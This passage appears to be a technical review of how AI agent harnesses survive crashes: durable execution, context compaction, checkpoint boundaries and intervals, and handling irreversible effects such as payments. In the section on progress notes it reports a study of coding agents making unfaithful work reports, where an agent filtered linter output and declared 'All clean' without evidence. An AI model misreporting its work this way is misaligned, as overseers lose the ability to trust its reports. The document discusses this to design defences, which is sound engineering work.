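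Van Dongen's first criticism is that checkpoints restart work too coarsely. If a tool calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database, and the process dies after the email, a restart runs all three steps from the beginning. LangChain's *Durable execution* confirms that LangGraph resumes at the beginning of the node where it stopped. But a developer can wrap each step in a "task", and LangGraph then stores each result and reuses it. Van Dongen also warns that when one of ten parallel agents fails, the others may have to redo their work. LangGraph avoids this if the agents are separate nodes, because it stores each node's output as the node finishes. The criticism applies more to CrewAI's default, under which a long task that fails near its end starts again from the beginning.

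Van Dongen is right that nothing detects the failure. LangGraph is a library, so it stops when its process dies, and the run resumes only when another program calls LangGraph again with the same run identifier. LangChain provides a way to save and stop cleanly before a planned shutdown, but that doesn't help when a process dies without warning. Van Dongen is also right that two processes can work on the same run, for example when an old process that was presumed dead starts running again. LangChain's guide to durable execution describes no lock to prevent this, and no way to keep an old run on the version of the code it started with.

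LangChain says anyone using LangGraph with saved state "already [has] durable execution enabled". That depends on the definition of durable execution. LangGraph can return recorded results after a crash, but the developer has to separate the calls, restart the run and prevent a second writer. A durable execution engine handles more of this, but the developer must write the agent's loop so that it replays identically and must operate another service. MongoDB adds that these engines were designed for conventional business software, not for the large numbers of short runs that agents produce. For a billing job that an operator watches, LangGraph in "sync" mode and a small program that restarts it would probably be enough. An engine is easier to justify when jobs run overnight, wait days for approval or move money.

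### Discarding and rebuilding the sandbox

Replaying a log returns the recorded results without running the commands again, so it works only if the workspace still exists. If the sandbox was lost along with the harness, the log would show that the agent edited the billing code at step 14, but the edit would be gone. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that pairs log entries with saved versions of the files and restores the matching version before the agent continues.

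Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, worked out when a sandbox holds nothing that the system can't rebuild. TenonAgent frees memory by destroying idle sandboxes between actions and recreating them later. It does so only under four conditions:

- The controller, outside the sandbox, holds the messages and all record of progress.
- Each action runs as a fresh process, and no later action needs a background server, open connection or shell session that an earlier one left behind.
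- Every file that later actions need is in designated folders, and a standard image can recreate the rest.
- The current action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded their outcomes.

Fixed program checks decide whether the conditions hold, with no model involved. The controller blocks new actions, copies the designated folders to persistent storage, commits a recovery record, and only then destroys the sandbox. If anything fails before the record is committed, the sandbox stays. If rebuilding fails later, the controller blocks the agent and tries again, so the agent never continues in an incomplete workspace.

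In the tests, every task succeeded even when the sandboxes needed 8.6 times the available memory. Much of that success comes from TenonAgent's control over when actions start and how fast they run, so the result doesn't measure rebuilding alone. The four conditions are still useful for checking an agent's design. The billing job would fail the second if step 27 relied on a database session opened at step 25, and it would fail the fourth while the migration command was running. A crash at either point would lose something that can't be recovered from the log.

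### When the context no longer fits

A run can also lose state without crashing. Models accept a limited amount of text, so when a long run approaches the limit, most harnesses have the model write a summary, a step called compaction. The agent then works from the summary, even if the log still has every message.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how compaction affects scores on long software and research tasks. Forcing compaction earlier and more often made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one of the three benchmarks. The paper suggests that compaction usually did little harm because the agent's progress was in files, which it could read again.

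Rules had no such backup. One benchmark asks the agent to rebuild a program and forbids it to copy the original, use the internet or base its version on the original. These three rules appear only in the first message. On average, about one was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, although the harness had asked the model to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, and Opus 4.6 left out 0.5. Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A language model did the labelling, and a second one put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, so the gap between the categories is more reliable than the exact rates. In the billing job, a summary might lose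 an instruction not to email customers before the tests pass, while the new column layout would survive because it is in the code.

A summary can also change an instruction. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. Omissions were far more common, making up about 90% of the failures they found. Because most errors affected the agent's behaviour within three steps, their system checks the summary against what the agent does next. The agent continues from the full context while a model writes the summary, and the system then compares the summary with the agent's actions. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points, though the models tested were much smaller than the leading ones.

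*T1* (2026), an account of training an agent to work in a terminal, reports a configuration error that made 98.3% of full summaries fail and left agents with only a fragment of the history. The agents redid finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

Salle and colleagues found that saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it did not raise any model's score, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell to about 0.24 on the benchmark where it had already declined. It is safer for the harness to put the essential items back into the agent's context itself. Joshi lists the standing rules, copied again from their source files; the user's own messages, word for word up to a size limit; and facts the harness has measured, such as which files changed and which commands fail. Approvals given by clicking a button need particular care because some harnesses store them as tool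 results, which a summary can drop even if the harness preserves everything the user typed.

### Progress notes on disk

Many agents also keep notes in a file, which they read after a compaction or a restart. MongoDB describes an extreme version, the "Ralph Wiggum loop", which starts the agent from scratch each round with the same instructions and keeps all progress in files. Notes are simple to keep, people can read them, and they record things that a log of calls doesn't show directly, such as why the agent rejected an approach.

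Their weakness is that the agent writes them and can record more than it established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for faults in code, and filtered its output to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but that line shows only that the linter ran and changed nothing. An agent that later resumed from such a note would have no reason to check again. The recommendation is to store each outcome with its evidence and list pending checks separately.

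*Handoff Debt* (2026), a paper on agents that take over interrupted work, gives a two-part format for handoff notes. The harness uses its own records to fill in the changed files, the last test command and its result, and whether the task is finished. The previous agent adds its understanding of the problem, its remaining doubts and the next step it recommends. The successor can then tell which statements came from a program and which from a model.

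For the billing job, a note reading "migration nearly done, tests pass" would be worse than no note, because the tests ran at step 24, before the migration began. In a better note, the harness would record that steps 25 and 26 returned without errors, that step 27 started but has no result, and that the tests last ran before all three. The agent would add that it was copying renewal dates and had not yet compared any of them with the originals.

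## Taking checkpoints: what to save, how often and at what cost

An event log records that the agent overwrote a file, but restoring the old contents requires a copy made beforehand. A checkpoint is such a copy, and its recovery boundary is the state it restores. A rollback leaves everything outside that boundary unchanged. Suppose the billing job fails its final tests and the harness rolls back to step 24 using a checkpoint that covers only the project's files. The rollback restores the old code, but the test server still has the later code in memory, the staging database still has its new layout and the customer has still been charged.

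### Three recovery boundaries

*Safe to Resume?*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, sorts 12 checkpoint systems for agents by boundary, meaning what each one saves. A framework checkpoint saves what the agent framework holds, such as messages and task results. A workspace checkpoint saves project files, sometimes with the conversation. The widest kind saves a whole operating environment, including the memory of running programs. The table covers the paper's five main examples, plus Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Hermes is a general-purpose agent, and Cline is a coding agent that runs inside a code editor. None of the seven restores outside services.

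| System | Boundary | What it captures | When | What it leaves out inside the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework | Messages, intermediate results, nodes due next | After each super-step | Files, running programs |
| CrewAI | Framework | Task progress and outputs, agents' memory | When a task finishes, by default | Files, running programs |
| Hermes | Workspace | Project files; a restore also removes the latest turn of conversation | Before a file write or a command it recognises as destructive, once the user turns checkpoints on | Files over 10 MB, files outside the project, running programs |
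| Cline | Workspace | All project files, matched to a point in the task history | After file edits and terminal commands | Installed system software, files outside the project, running programs |
| Claude Code | Workspace | Files that its editing tools changed, and the conversation | At each user prompt | Most changes by shell commands and helper agents, linked files, running programs |
| Gemini CLI | Workspace | Project files, the conversation and the pending tool call | Before a file edit that the user approves, once the user turns checkpoints on | Files outside the project, running programs |
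| E2B | Whole sandbox | All files and memory, including running programs | When the developer's code asks for it | Nothing |

When an agent works alone, when checkpoints are taken matters as much as what they save. Claude Code makes one checkpoint per user prompt, so if an operator starts the billing job with a single prompt and leaves, the only checkpoint is at the start. Anthropic describes the feature as a way to recover quickly within a session and recommends Git for permanent history. An unattended run needs a harness that takes its own checkpoints between steps.

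Rewinding can also miss changes made by shell commands. In the guide to its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, Anthropic warns that a rewind doesn't undo a shell command's changes to a file unless an editing tool had already changed that file. Gemini CLI's rewind command also reverts only changes made by the editing tools, according to Google's *Rewind*, while its separate restore command returns every project file to a snapshot.

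The text of a command rarely reveals what it will change. A command that runs a script looks the same whether the script rewrites 100 files or prints the date. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,483 shell commands from agents working in a terminal for *Crab*, a paper on saving agent sandboxes. Shell commands made up 60% of all tool calls, and only about 5% of the commands contained the symbol that redirects output to a file.

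In *An important update*, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free, Pro and Ultra users on 18 June 2026 and that Google would replace it with Antigravity CLI. Customers with enterprise licences or paid API keys keep access to Gemini CLI. The announcement says Antigravity CLI won't match every feature at first and doesn't mention checkpoints, so a team that relies on them should test for them before switching.

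### Four ways to take a snapshot

A shadow Git repository keeps a version history separate from the project's own. At each checkpoint, the tool stores any file versions it hasn't already stored, along with a list of which version belongs at which path. A rollback writes the listed versions back into the workspace. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, Gemini CLI puts the repository in the user's home directory. An agent with write access there could delete it along with the project's files.

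Copy-on-write avoids copying data when a checkpoint is saved. The filesystem keeps existing data blocks unchanged and writes later changes to new blocks, so a snapshot takes up almost no space at first and grows only as the agent changes data. On the ZFS filesystem, Wu, Chang and colleagues measured snapshot times of at most 22 milliseconds, even after a thousand new files. A layered filesystem applies the same idea to a stack of folders. It reads each file from the highest layer that contains it and writes changes to the top layer. A checkpoint makes the top layer read-only and adds an empty one above it.

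A process dump saves running programs. The Linux tool CRIU freezes a process, writes its memory and its list of open files to disk, and can later rebuild the process from them. Dumps take longer when there is more memory to save or when more sandboxes share a disk. In tests on one server, 16 simultaneous dumps of 128 MB took 1.3 seconds, while 64 dumps of 1 GB took 47 seconds. The kernel marks which pages of memory a process has changed, so later dumps can save only those pages. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined such partial dumps with copy-on-write files and took snapshots 10 times faster than a baseline that saved all memory and files each time.

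A virtual-machine snapshot pauses the whole machine and saves its memory and disk, including the operating system. The operator doesn't need to know which processes matter, but the snapshot also saves a lot of state that the agent never uses. Wu, Chang and colleagues report a delay of more than four seconds on E2B's hosted service. Process dumps and machine snapshots also copy any password in memory, so the checkpoint store needs the same protection as the credentials.

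### Saving only the changes

Consecutive checkpoints of an agent's sandbox are nearly identical. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to cut the time to save files and process memory together to about 11 milliseconds and the time to restore them to about 2. The first version of the paper reported 14 and 5 milliseconds.

DeltaBox takes a checkpoint while the agent waits for the model's reply and no command is running. It has the kernel fork the agent's worker process, creating a duplicate that shares each page of the original's memory until one of them changes that page. It freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template. At the same time, it makes the top layer of the filesystem read-only and adds a new layer above it. CRIU then writes the changed memory to disk in the background.

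To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox ends the current worker, switches the filesystem to the layers that belonged to that checkpoint, and forks the frozen template. The new copy continues from the instruction after the save, without reading its memory from disk. An ordinary layered filesystem fixes its layers when it starts, so changing them means restarting the worker, which took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in these workloads. If DeltaBox has discarded the template to free memory, it restores from the dump in about 9 milliseconds.

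The main test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. The agents searched for a fix by trying several continuations from the same point and going back to earlier points, averaging 26 saves and 28 restores per search. Dong and colleagues replayed the recorded saves and restores on six systems that all restored both files and processes.

| Method | Average save (ms) | Average restore (ms) |
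|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then rerun the recorded commands | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker incremental snapshot | 648 | 2,568 |
| CRIU dump plus copied files | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox, which saves whole virtual machines | 840 | 644 |
| E2B, run on the researchers' own server | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 11 | 2 |

In a replay of 12 full searches, saving and restoring added 1% to 2% to model and action time, compared with 64% to 86% for E2B and 74% to 104% for CubeSandbox.

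Such a search restores as often as it saves. The billing job might restore once, and nobody would notice whether that took 2 milliseconds or half a second, so the faster save is more useful for ordinary work. Unlike a virtual-machine snapshot, DeltaBox restores only the task's own folder and the agent's processes, so files elsewhere in the machine keep their current contents. The dumps are on the virtual machine's own disk, so an operator who wants them to outlive the machine, or to be out of the agent's reach, has to copy them elsewhere.

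Frozen templates also accumulate, and without a limit, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and skip checkpoints for actions that only read files, which accounted for 77% of the checkpoints in one of its tests. It classifies an action by checking the command against a list of read-only programs and treats anything else as a change.

### Deciding what needs saving

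Crab classifies each step after it has run, based on what changed. It relays messages between the agent and the model. When the agent sends its next request, the previous step must have finished, so Crab checks the sandbox then. A small monitor in the Linux kernel records which files the step created, changed, renamed or deleted. Crab also checks whether any process started or ended, and whether a surviving process changed its memory.

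Crab counts only net changes since the last checkpoint, so a short-lived process that has already ended leaves nothing to save. Depending on those changes, Crab saves files, processes, both or neither. It saves while the model is working and holds back the model's reply until the save is complete.

Each restore point pairs the latest saved processes with the latest saved files. If step 11 changes only files, for example, its restore point combines the new file snapshot with the process dump from an earlier step. Crab publishes a restore point only when both parts are complete, so a later restore can't use one left unfinished by a crash during a save.

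For their main test, Wu, Chang and colleagues gave each of three agents 100 tasks that it could solve without a crash. They replayed the recorded runs and crashed each one once at a random step. Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks and tests the state of the sandbox itself, while SWE-bench depends mainly on the final code change.

| Recovery after the crash | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench | Longest time, against a run without a crash |
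|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% correct | 8% | 9% | Not measured |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% | Not measured |
| Restart from the beginning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.67 times |
| Save everything at every step | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.78 times |
| Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.02 times |

Saving only files and conversation was enough for code repair but far from enough for terminal work, where later steps often depended on a program that an earlier step had left running. Saving everything was slowest with 96 sandboxes on one server, because they competed for the same disks. Crab avoided most of that disk traffic and skipped the checkpoint at up to 87% of steps. On 2,063 steps labelled by hand, it missed no changes and made some unnecessary file snapshots, which took only milliseconds.

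The replays hold the model's choices fixed, so they measure whether the state was restored, not how an agent copes when some of it is missing. A smaller test with 50 tasks compared replays with a live model. With only the conversation restored, the live model solved 28% of the tasks, against 6% in replay, because it could rebuild some of what was missing. With the conversation and files restored, it solved 34%, against 48% in replay. The live model sometimes noticed that something was missing and made things worse by trying to repair it.

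After a crash at step 27 of the billing job, Crab would send the migration command again, as LangGraph and Temporal would. Crab restores the last checkpoint and then repeats the interrupted command. This is safe only for effects inside the sandbox, because the restore removes them.

### When files and conversation don't match

A checkpoint can contain accurate copies of every part and still be wrong as a whole if the copies come from different moments. Wu, Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. A restore then brings back the files from before the cleaning but keeps the conversation from after the scan. The agent reads that the files passed and releases the project with the malware still in it.

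Their model builds on work by Chandy and Lamport on systems made of many communicating computers. In this model, a checkpoint that includes an event must also include every earlier event that led to it. The checkpoint in the malware case breaks this rule because it includes the passing scan but not the cleaning that led to it.

In the billing job, a mismatch in either direction breaks the rule. If the conversation comes from step 24 and the files from step 18, the conversation contains test results for code that is no longer in the workspace. If the files come from step 24 and the conversation from step 18, the workspace contains edits that the conversation doesn't record, and the agent may make them again. A cause without its effect is acceptable because the harness can still produce the effect. For example, if the log contains a request to edit a file and the file is unchanged, the harness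 can make the edit after the restore.

Cline, Claude Code and Gemini CLI let users break the rule by restoring the files alone or the conversation alone. Google notes that after a files-only restore, the user may need to tell the model that the files have changed. Kiro, another coding tool, avoids this problem by rewinding the conversation with the files. Wu, Li and colleagues tested five frameworks and found that recovery failures were common.

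The conversation after a checkpoint is useful because it shows which approach failed, but keeping it after restoring older files can mislead the agent about what those files contain. The system in *AgentRewind* avoids this mismatch by restoring files and conversation from the same point, then adding a summary of the abandoned attempt to the context.

Saving between tool calls makes it easy to capture agent and sandbox states that match, because nothing in the sandbox should be changing then except programs that earlier steps left running. DeltaBox, Crab and Planarian all take their snapshots at that point. When the agent runs inside the sandbox, Crab doesn't save the agent's memory every time, so a restore may combine an agent whose memory ends at step 2 with files from step 3. Crab then answers the agent's requests from its record of earlier replies until the agent has caught up, without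 running any command again.

Almost any rollback past an external effect breaks the rule, because the outside service isn't rolled back too. If the billing job returns to step 24 after the renewal, the charge still exists, but the request that caused it, at step 30, is missing from the restored conversation. Guo and colleagues describe a smaller version of this problem, in which an agent corrects database records and writes a report on its corrections. Rolling back only the report leaves the records changed, with nothing to explain why.

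### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints cost time to take, while infrequent ones lose more work at each failure. John Young published the standard approximation for the best interval in 1974. Let *C* be the time a checkpoint costs, *M* the average time between failures and *T* the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the run. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and so destroys *T*/2 of work, and failures arrive once every *M*, so repeated work takes up *T*/(2*M*). The total overhead is

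*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where the slope is zero, meaning *C*/*T*² = 1/(2*M*), which gives

*T* = √(2*CM*).

With a failure every 30 minutes and a checkpoint that takes 2 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints is about 85 seconds, and the total overhead is 4.7%. With DeltaBox's 11-millisecond checkpoint, the interval falls to about 6 seconds and the overhead to 0.35%. If failures come only once a day, the best interval for the 2-second checkpoint is about 10 minutes. The exact interval matters little, because doubling or halving it raises the overhead by only a quarter, from 4.7% to 5.9% in the first case.

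The formula needs some adjustment for agents because a save has to wait for the gap between tool calls, so the interval should be counted in steps. The typical step in Crab's terminal tests took 3.3 seconds, so an 85-second interval is about 25 steps and a 6-second interval is about two.

*C* should also be the agent's delay, not the time the save takes in the background. With Crab, the median task had no delay, and the most delayed 5% of tasks were held up for at least 0.44% of their running time with 64 sandboxes on the server and at least 3.65% with 96. When the delay is near zero, the formula implies saving after every step that changed something, and storage for old checkpoints becomes the main overhead.

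### How long to keep old checkpoints

Young's formula assumes that someone notices a failure as soon as it happens, so that the latest checkpoint is always good. That holds for a crash but not for a mistake like the misread column, which happens at step 12 and is noticed only at step 30.

If an error goes unnoticed for a time *L*, the run has to return to the last checkpoint before the error and loses *L* + *T*/2 of work on average. This adds *L*/*M* to the formula. That term doesn't contain *T*, so the best interval stays the same, but the operator has to keep more checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 85 seconds and an error that goes unnoticed for half an hour, up to 22 checkpoints contain the error, so the operator needs at least 23. At 6-second intervals, the number is about 290. If the billing job saved after each step, 19 checkpoints would contain the column error by the end of step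 30, and the most recent clean one would be the twentieth from the end.

Default limits on stored checkpoints vary widely. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and 500 MB in total. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. LangGraph, Cline and E2B delete nothing unless a user sets or requests deletion. Anyone relying on a cap should check that checkpoints will last at least as long as the longest delay they expect between a mistake and its discovery.

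Keeping every file checkpoint is often practical because copy-on write stores only changes, but checkpoints of process memory may take too much space. One compromise is to keep all recent checkpoints and delete some of the older ones, so that the gaps between them grow with age. If each gap is about twice as long as the next, more recent one, a few dozen checkpoints can cover a very long run, and undoing an old mistake means going back at most about twice as far as necessary.

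When later checkpoints store only their differences from an old one, deleting the old one can make them unusable. DeltaBox deletes a saved memory dump only if no checkpoint that the run could still return to depends on it. Long chains of differences also slow a restore, so DeltaBox merges them in the background.

### When to save

Saving on a timer limits how much work a crash can destroy, whatever the agent is doing. The evaluation framework Inspect can save after a set number of turns, and the example in UK AISI's guide uses three. But the timing doesn't depend on what the agent is about to do, so a save can come just after a bad deletion, when the useful time to save was just before it.

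Saving before each risky action, as Hermes and Gemini CLI do, puts a restore point where the operator is most likely to need one. But the harness has to recognise the risk in advance, which it often can't do from the text of a shell command. Inside the sandbox, it can avoid guessing by saving after every step that changed something, so the newest checkpoint always holds the state from before the next action. Changes to an outside service don't show up in the sandbox, so the harness still has to recognise a risky call to one before making it.

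A step is verified when a check outside the agent's control has confirmed its result. Checkpoints saved after verified steps are the most likely to be good, but they are usually too far apart to be the only ones, because a crash just before the next check would lose all the work since the last checkpoint.

The billing job would benefit from all three. The harness could save the workspace and conversation automatically after every step that changes a file, and mark the checkpoint at step 24 as verified once the tests pass. Before step 25, it would take a snapshot of the staging database and record which workspace checkpoint belongs with it. It would keep the marked checkpoints until a person accepts the finished work, and delete some of the others sooner. It should also keep the checkpoint from step 10, when planning ended, because that one was saved before the mistake. The agent's tests rely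 on the same misreading of the column as its code, so they pass at step 24 even though that checkpoint contains the error. Returning to step 10 would mean repeating only one correct step, step 11.

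## Handling effects that a checkpoint cannot undo

Suppose the renewal at step 30 of the billing job costs $1,200 and the payment service's reply gets lost, so the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. Restoring a checkpoint can't resolve this, because it doesn't change the payment service's records.

The harness must respond the same way whether or not the charge went through, and each obvious response is wrong in one of the two cases.

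| Response | If the charge went through | If the request never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | The customer pays twice | Correct |
| Assume success and carry on | Correct | The subscription goes unpaid and the final report is false |
| Refund the customer and give up | The refund offsets the charge | The company gives away $1,200, if the service allows a credit with no matching charge |

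A better model would not choose more reliably, because its input is the same in both cases. The harness needs either more information or a service where a wrong guess does no harm.

### Recording before or after the action

An event log alone cannot guarantee that a customer is charged exactly once for a renewal, because the harness can crash between making the call and recording it. If the harness records the renewal after the call, a crash between the two leaves a charge with no record, and the resumed run charges the customer again. If it records the renewal first, the same crash leaves a record with no charge, and the resumed run skips the renewal.

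In their study of rollback, Wu, Li and colleagues tested both orders, acting first and recording first, on 96 workflows, of which 30 made payments, 31 sent messages and 35 created or changed resources. They interrupted each workflow between the action and the record, then resumed it from its latest checkpoint. Acting first failed in 90 workflows and recording first failed in 93. The researchers chose where to interrupt the workflows, so the test doesn't measure how often crashes happen at that point.

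Logging the start and result of each call separately avoids a false entry, but the outcome is unknown if the run crashes between the two, as it did at step 27. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) allows a resumed run to stop and report that the outcome is unknown, return the recorded result if there is one, or repeat the step in a way that leaves the outside service in the intended state however many times it runs.

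*Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices. One of its tests killed the agent's process just after an outside service had committed the third of six stages. With a guarded log, the run paused, and the service recorded nothing more until the caller explicitly asked for a retry at least 30 seconds later. The experiment compared four ways of recovering, and all 24 runs ended with the correct output. However, the service recorded 174 effects instead of the expected 144 (six for each run), and checking the output would not have revealed the 30 repeats.

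### Eight ways an effect can go wrong

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes eight anomalies, including charging twice, assuming success and refunding blindly. Its model separates what happened in the world from what the caller has observed. If a payment's status is "unknown", only the caller's knowledge is uncertain, because the payment either happened or it didn't. The model then compares the effects that remain with how the job ended. A job commits when the harness accepts its work as finished, and aborts when the harness abandons it.

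| Family | Anomaly | In the billing job | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | The harness resends the renewal and the customer pays twice | A service that recognises a repeated request |
| Uncertainty | Missing effect | The harness finishes the job on the assumption that the renewal worked, but the request never arrived | A definite answer on whether it happened |
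| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The harness refunds a charge without knowing whether it exists | A definite answer before the refund |
| Workflow | Residue | The final tests fail and the harness abandons the job, but the charge stays | A refund that works, or a charge held back until the end |
| Workflow | Premature effect | The emails go out at step 34 and the final tests then fail | A preview, or a hold that expires |
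| Workflow | Contaminated effect | An email quotes the renewal date from a trial renewal that the harness later cancels | Identifiers that link the email to the renewal |
| Interaction | Conflicting effects | A support agent downgrades the customer's plan while the billing agent renews it, and the result depends on which request arrives first | A single program that puts the requests in order |
| Interaction | Phantom compensation | The customer sees the renewal and cancels a contract with a competitor, which a refund does not restore | Control over who sees the charge before it is final |

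The uncertainty family covers the three risky ways a caller can respond to an unknown outcome. Waiting, asking the service or handing the problem to a person adds no anomaly. Trofimov and Novikov count a blind refund as an error even if the charge exists, because the harness issued the refund on a guess. A refund tool avoids the guess if it looks for the charge itself and pays only when it finds one.

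In the other two families, a job can end badly even when every call succeeds. Workflow anomalies arise because effects become final before the job does, and interaction anomalies arise because another agent or an outsider acts on the same thing or reacts to it.

The catalogue leaves out planning mistakes, such as the misread column that led the agent to charge a customer whose renewal was months away. A harness that prevented all eight anomalies would still let the agent make that charge once.

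### What each remedy requires of the service

An idempotency key lets the harness send a request any number of times and get one effect. It works in four steps:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates an identifier for this renewal and writes it to the event log together with the full request.
2. The harness sends the request with the identifier attached.
3. The service makes the charge and stores the identifier and the result in the same database transaction, so that it can't do one without the other.
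4. If a request arrives with an identifier the service has already stored, the service returns the stored result and charges nothing.

A process that resumes after a crash resends the request with the key saved in the log. A key created at the moment of sending would not prevent a duplicate, as when a restored agent repeated a $500 transfer under a new identifier. The harness also has to resend the logged request instead of having the model write it again, because the model may change the amount.

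Keys have limits even when a service supports them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a key is valid only for a certain period. If a job resumes after a long weekend, the service may have deleted the key, in which case it will charge again. The stored result also describes the original request, not the present state, so if someone has since refunded the renewal, the repeated call still returns "paid".

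The harness can query the service to find out whether the charge exists. The service's own charge number was in the lost reply, so the query has to accept an identifier that the harness chose. A positive answer confirms the charge, but a negative one doesn't make it safe to resend the request, because the original may still be in a queue or the service may be reading an out-of-date copy of its data. A negative answer is reliable only if the service guarantees that an accepted request will take effect within a stated time or not at all. The harness can then wait until that time has passed and query again.

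Zhu and colleagues built a controller that tracks every situation consistent with the evidence so far, such as a charge that went through, never arrived or is still in the queue. It allows only actions that add no harm in any of these situations. In 37 scenarios, a fixed set of rules completed 28 jobs, as many as a search that planned several steps ahead. Two small language models with the same evidence and safety check completed 9 of 58 runs, and 30 of 58 when the planner also recommended the next action. The team wrote the scenarios and gave the controller a full list of how each service might behave, which a real harness rarely has. Even so, the results favour letting a program propose the recovery step.

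Dry runs and holds reduce the number of final effects that can go wrong. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget, but the agent can cancel only the hotel because the flight is non-refundable. Getting both price quotes first would have revealed the problem before either booking. A hold reserves the flight but lets the reservation lapse unless the agent confirms it. If the reply to a hold gets lost, the worst result is a reservation that expires.

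Many payment services can reserve an amount on a card and collect it later, so in the billing job the harness could reserve the $1,200 at step 30 and collect it after the final tests. Collecting the money still needs a key. This approach works only if the service offers these operations, and some actions have no harmless preview. For example, an agent negotiating a price can't learn the other side's reaction without making an offer.

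Release at commit means the harness puts an outgoing effect in an outbox, a stored list of effects to send, and sends it only when the job commits. If the job aborts, the harness deletes the entry. This requires little of the service, but the harness must control every route the agent could use to send something, and the agent must be able to continue without a real reply. The email at step 34 meets the second condition, but the renewal doesn't. A send from the outbox can also have an unknown outcome, so each entry needs its own key.

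The standard form of compensation is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. A saga divides a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with an operation that offsets it. If one fails, the system runs the offsetting operations for the completed transactions in reverse order, because a later transaction may depend on an earlier one.

The harness can refund the renewal only if it has the charge's identifier and the service still allows a refund at that point. A refund request can also time out, as Zhu and colleagues note, which leaves the refund's outcome unknown. Resending the request is safe only if the refund has a key too.

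### Three systems that combine the remedies

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) puts a small program called an adapter between the agent and each tool. The adapter declares which resources the call touches, its idempotency key, whether its effect is reversible, and how to undo it. Atomix makes reversible calls immediately and undoes them in reverse order if the job aborts. It holds irreversible calls, such as emails, and replies to the agent that the message is queued. It releases them only after every earlier job that touches the same resources has finished, which prevents conflicts between agents.

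One test of Atomix used retail customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and injected faults into 30% of tool calls, a rate chosen as a stress test, not as an estimate of real conditions. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly, while most alternatives, including saga compensation, finished between 0% and 7%. Replaying from a checkpoint finished 16, which is statistically indistinguishable from Atomix.

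Atomix and checkpoint replay differed much more when the effect was irreversible. In 500 trials, a job aborted and an email should not have been sent.

| Method | Emails sent wrongly, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool misclassified | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Two older methods also sent no emails wrongly, but they required developers to write 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The misclassified row shows how much Atomix depends on correct labels. Atomix also runs in a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues checked its protection against duplicates after a crash only with unit tests. A harness that may restart therefore needs more than the prototype provides.

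*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays more than Atomix does. It applies file changes to a shadow copy, puts every external effect in an outbox, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. For example, if an agent runs a cleanup command that stays within its permitted folder but deletes far more files than policy allows, Cordon counts the deletions in the shadow copy and discards them before they reach the real files.

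After a crash, Cordon asks for manual review if a command was partly complete. If Cordon had already sent an external effect, it resends that effect only with evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

The tests used 45 workflows in which individually reasonable steps added up to harm. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed the workflows around the kind of risk Cordon addresses, so these results are close to a best case for Cordon. Undoing local changes took a median of 4 milliseconds, and all 15 checks of resumed runs passed.

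*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies on undoing effects and does not delay any. RAC plugs into an existing agent framework and logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool, and finally undoes all completed calls in reverse order. Developers can specify which tool undoes which, or RAC can ask a model to decide.

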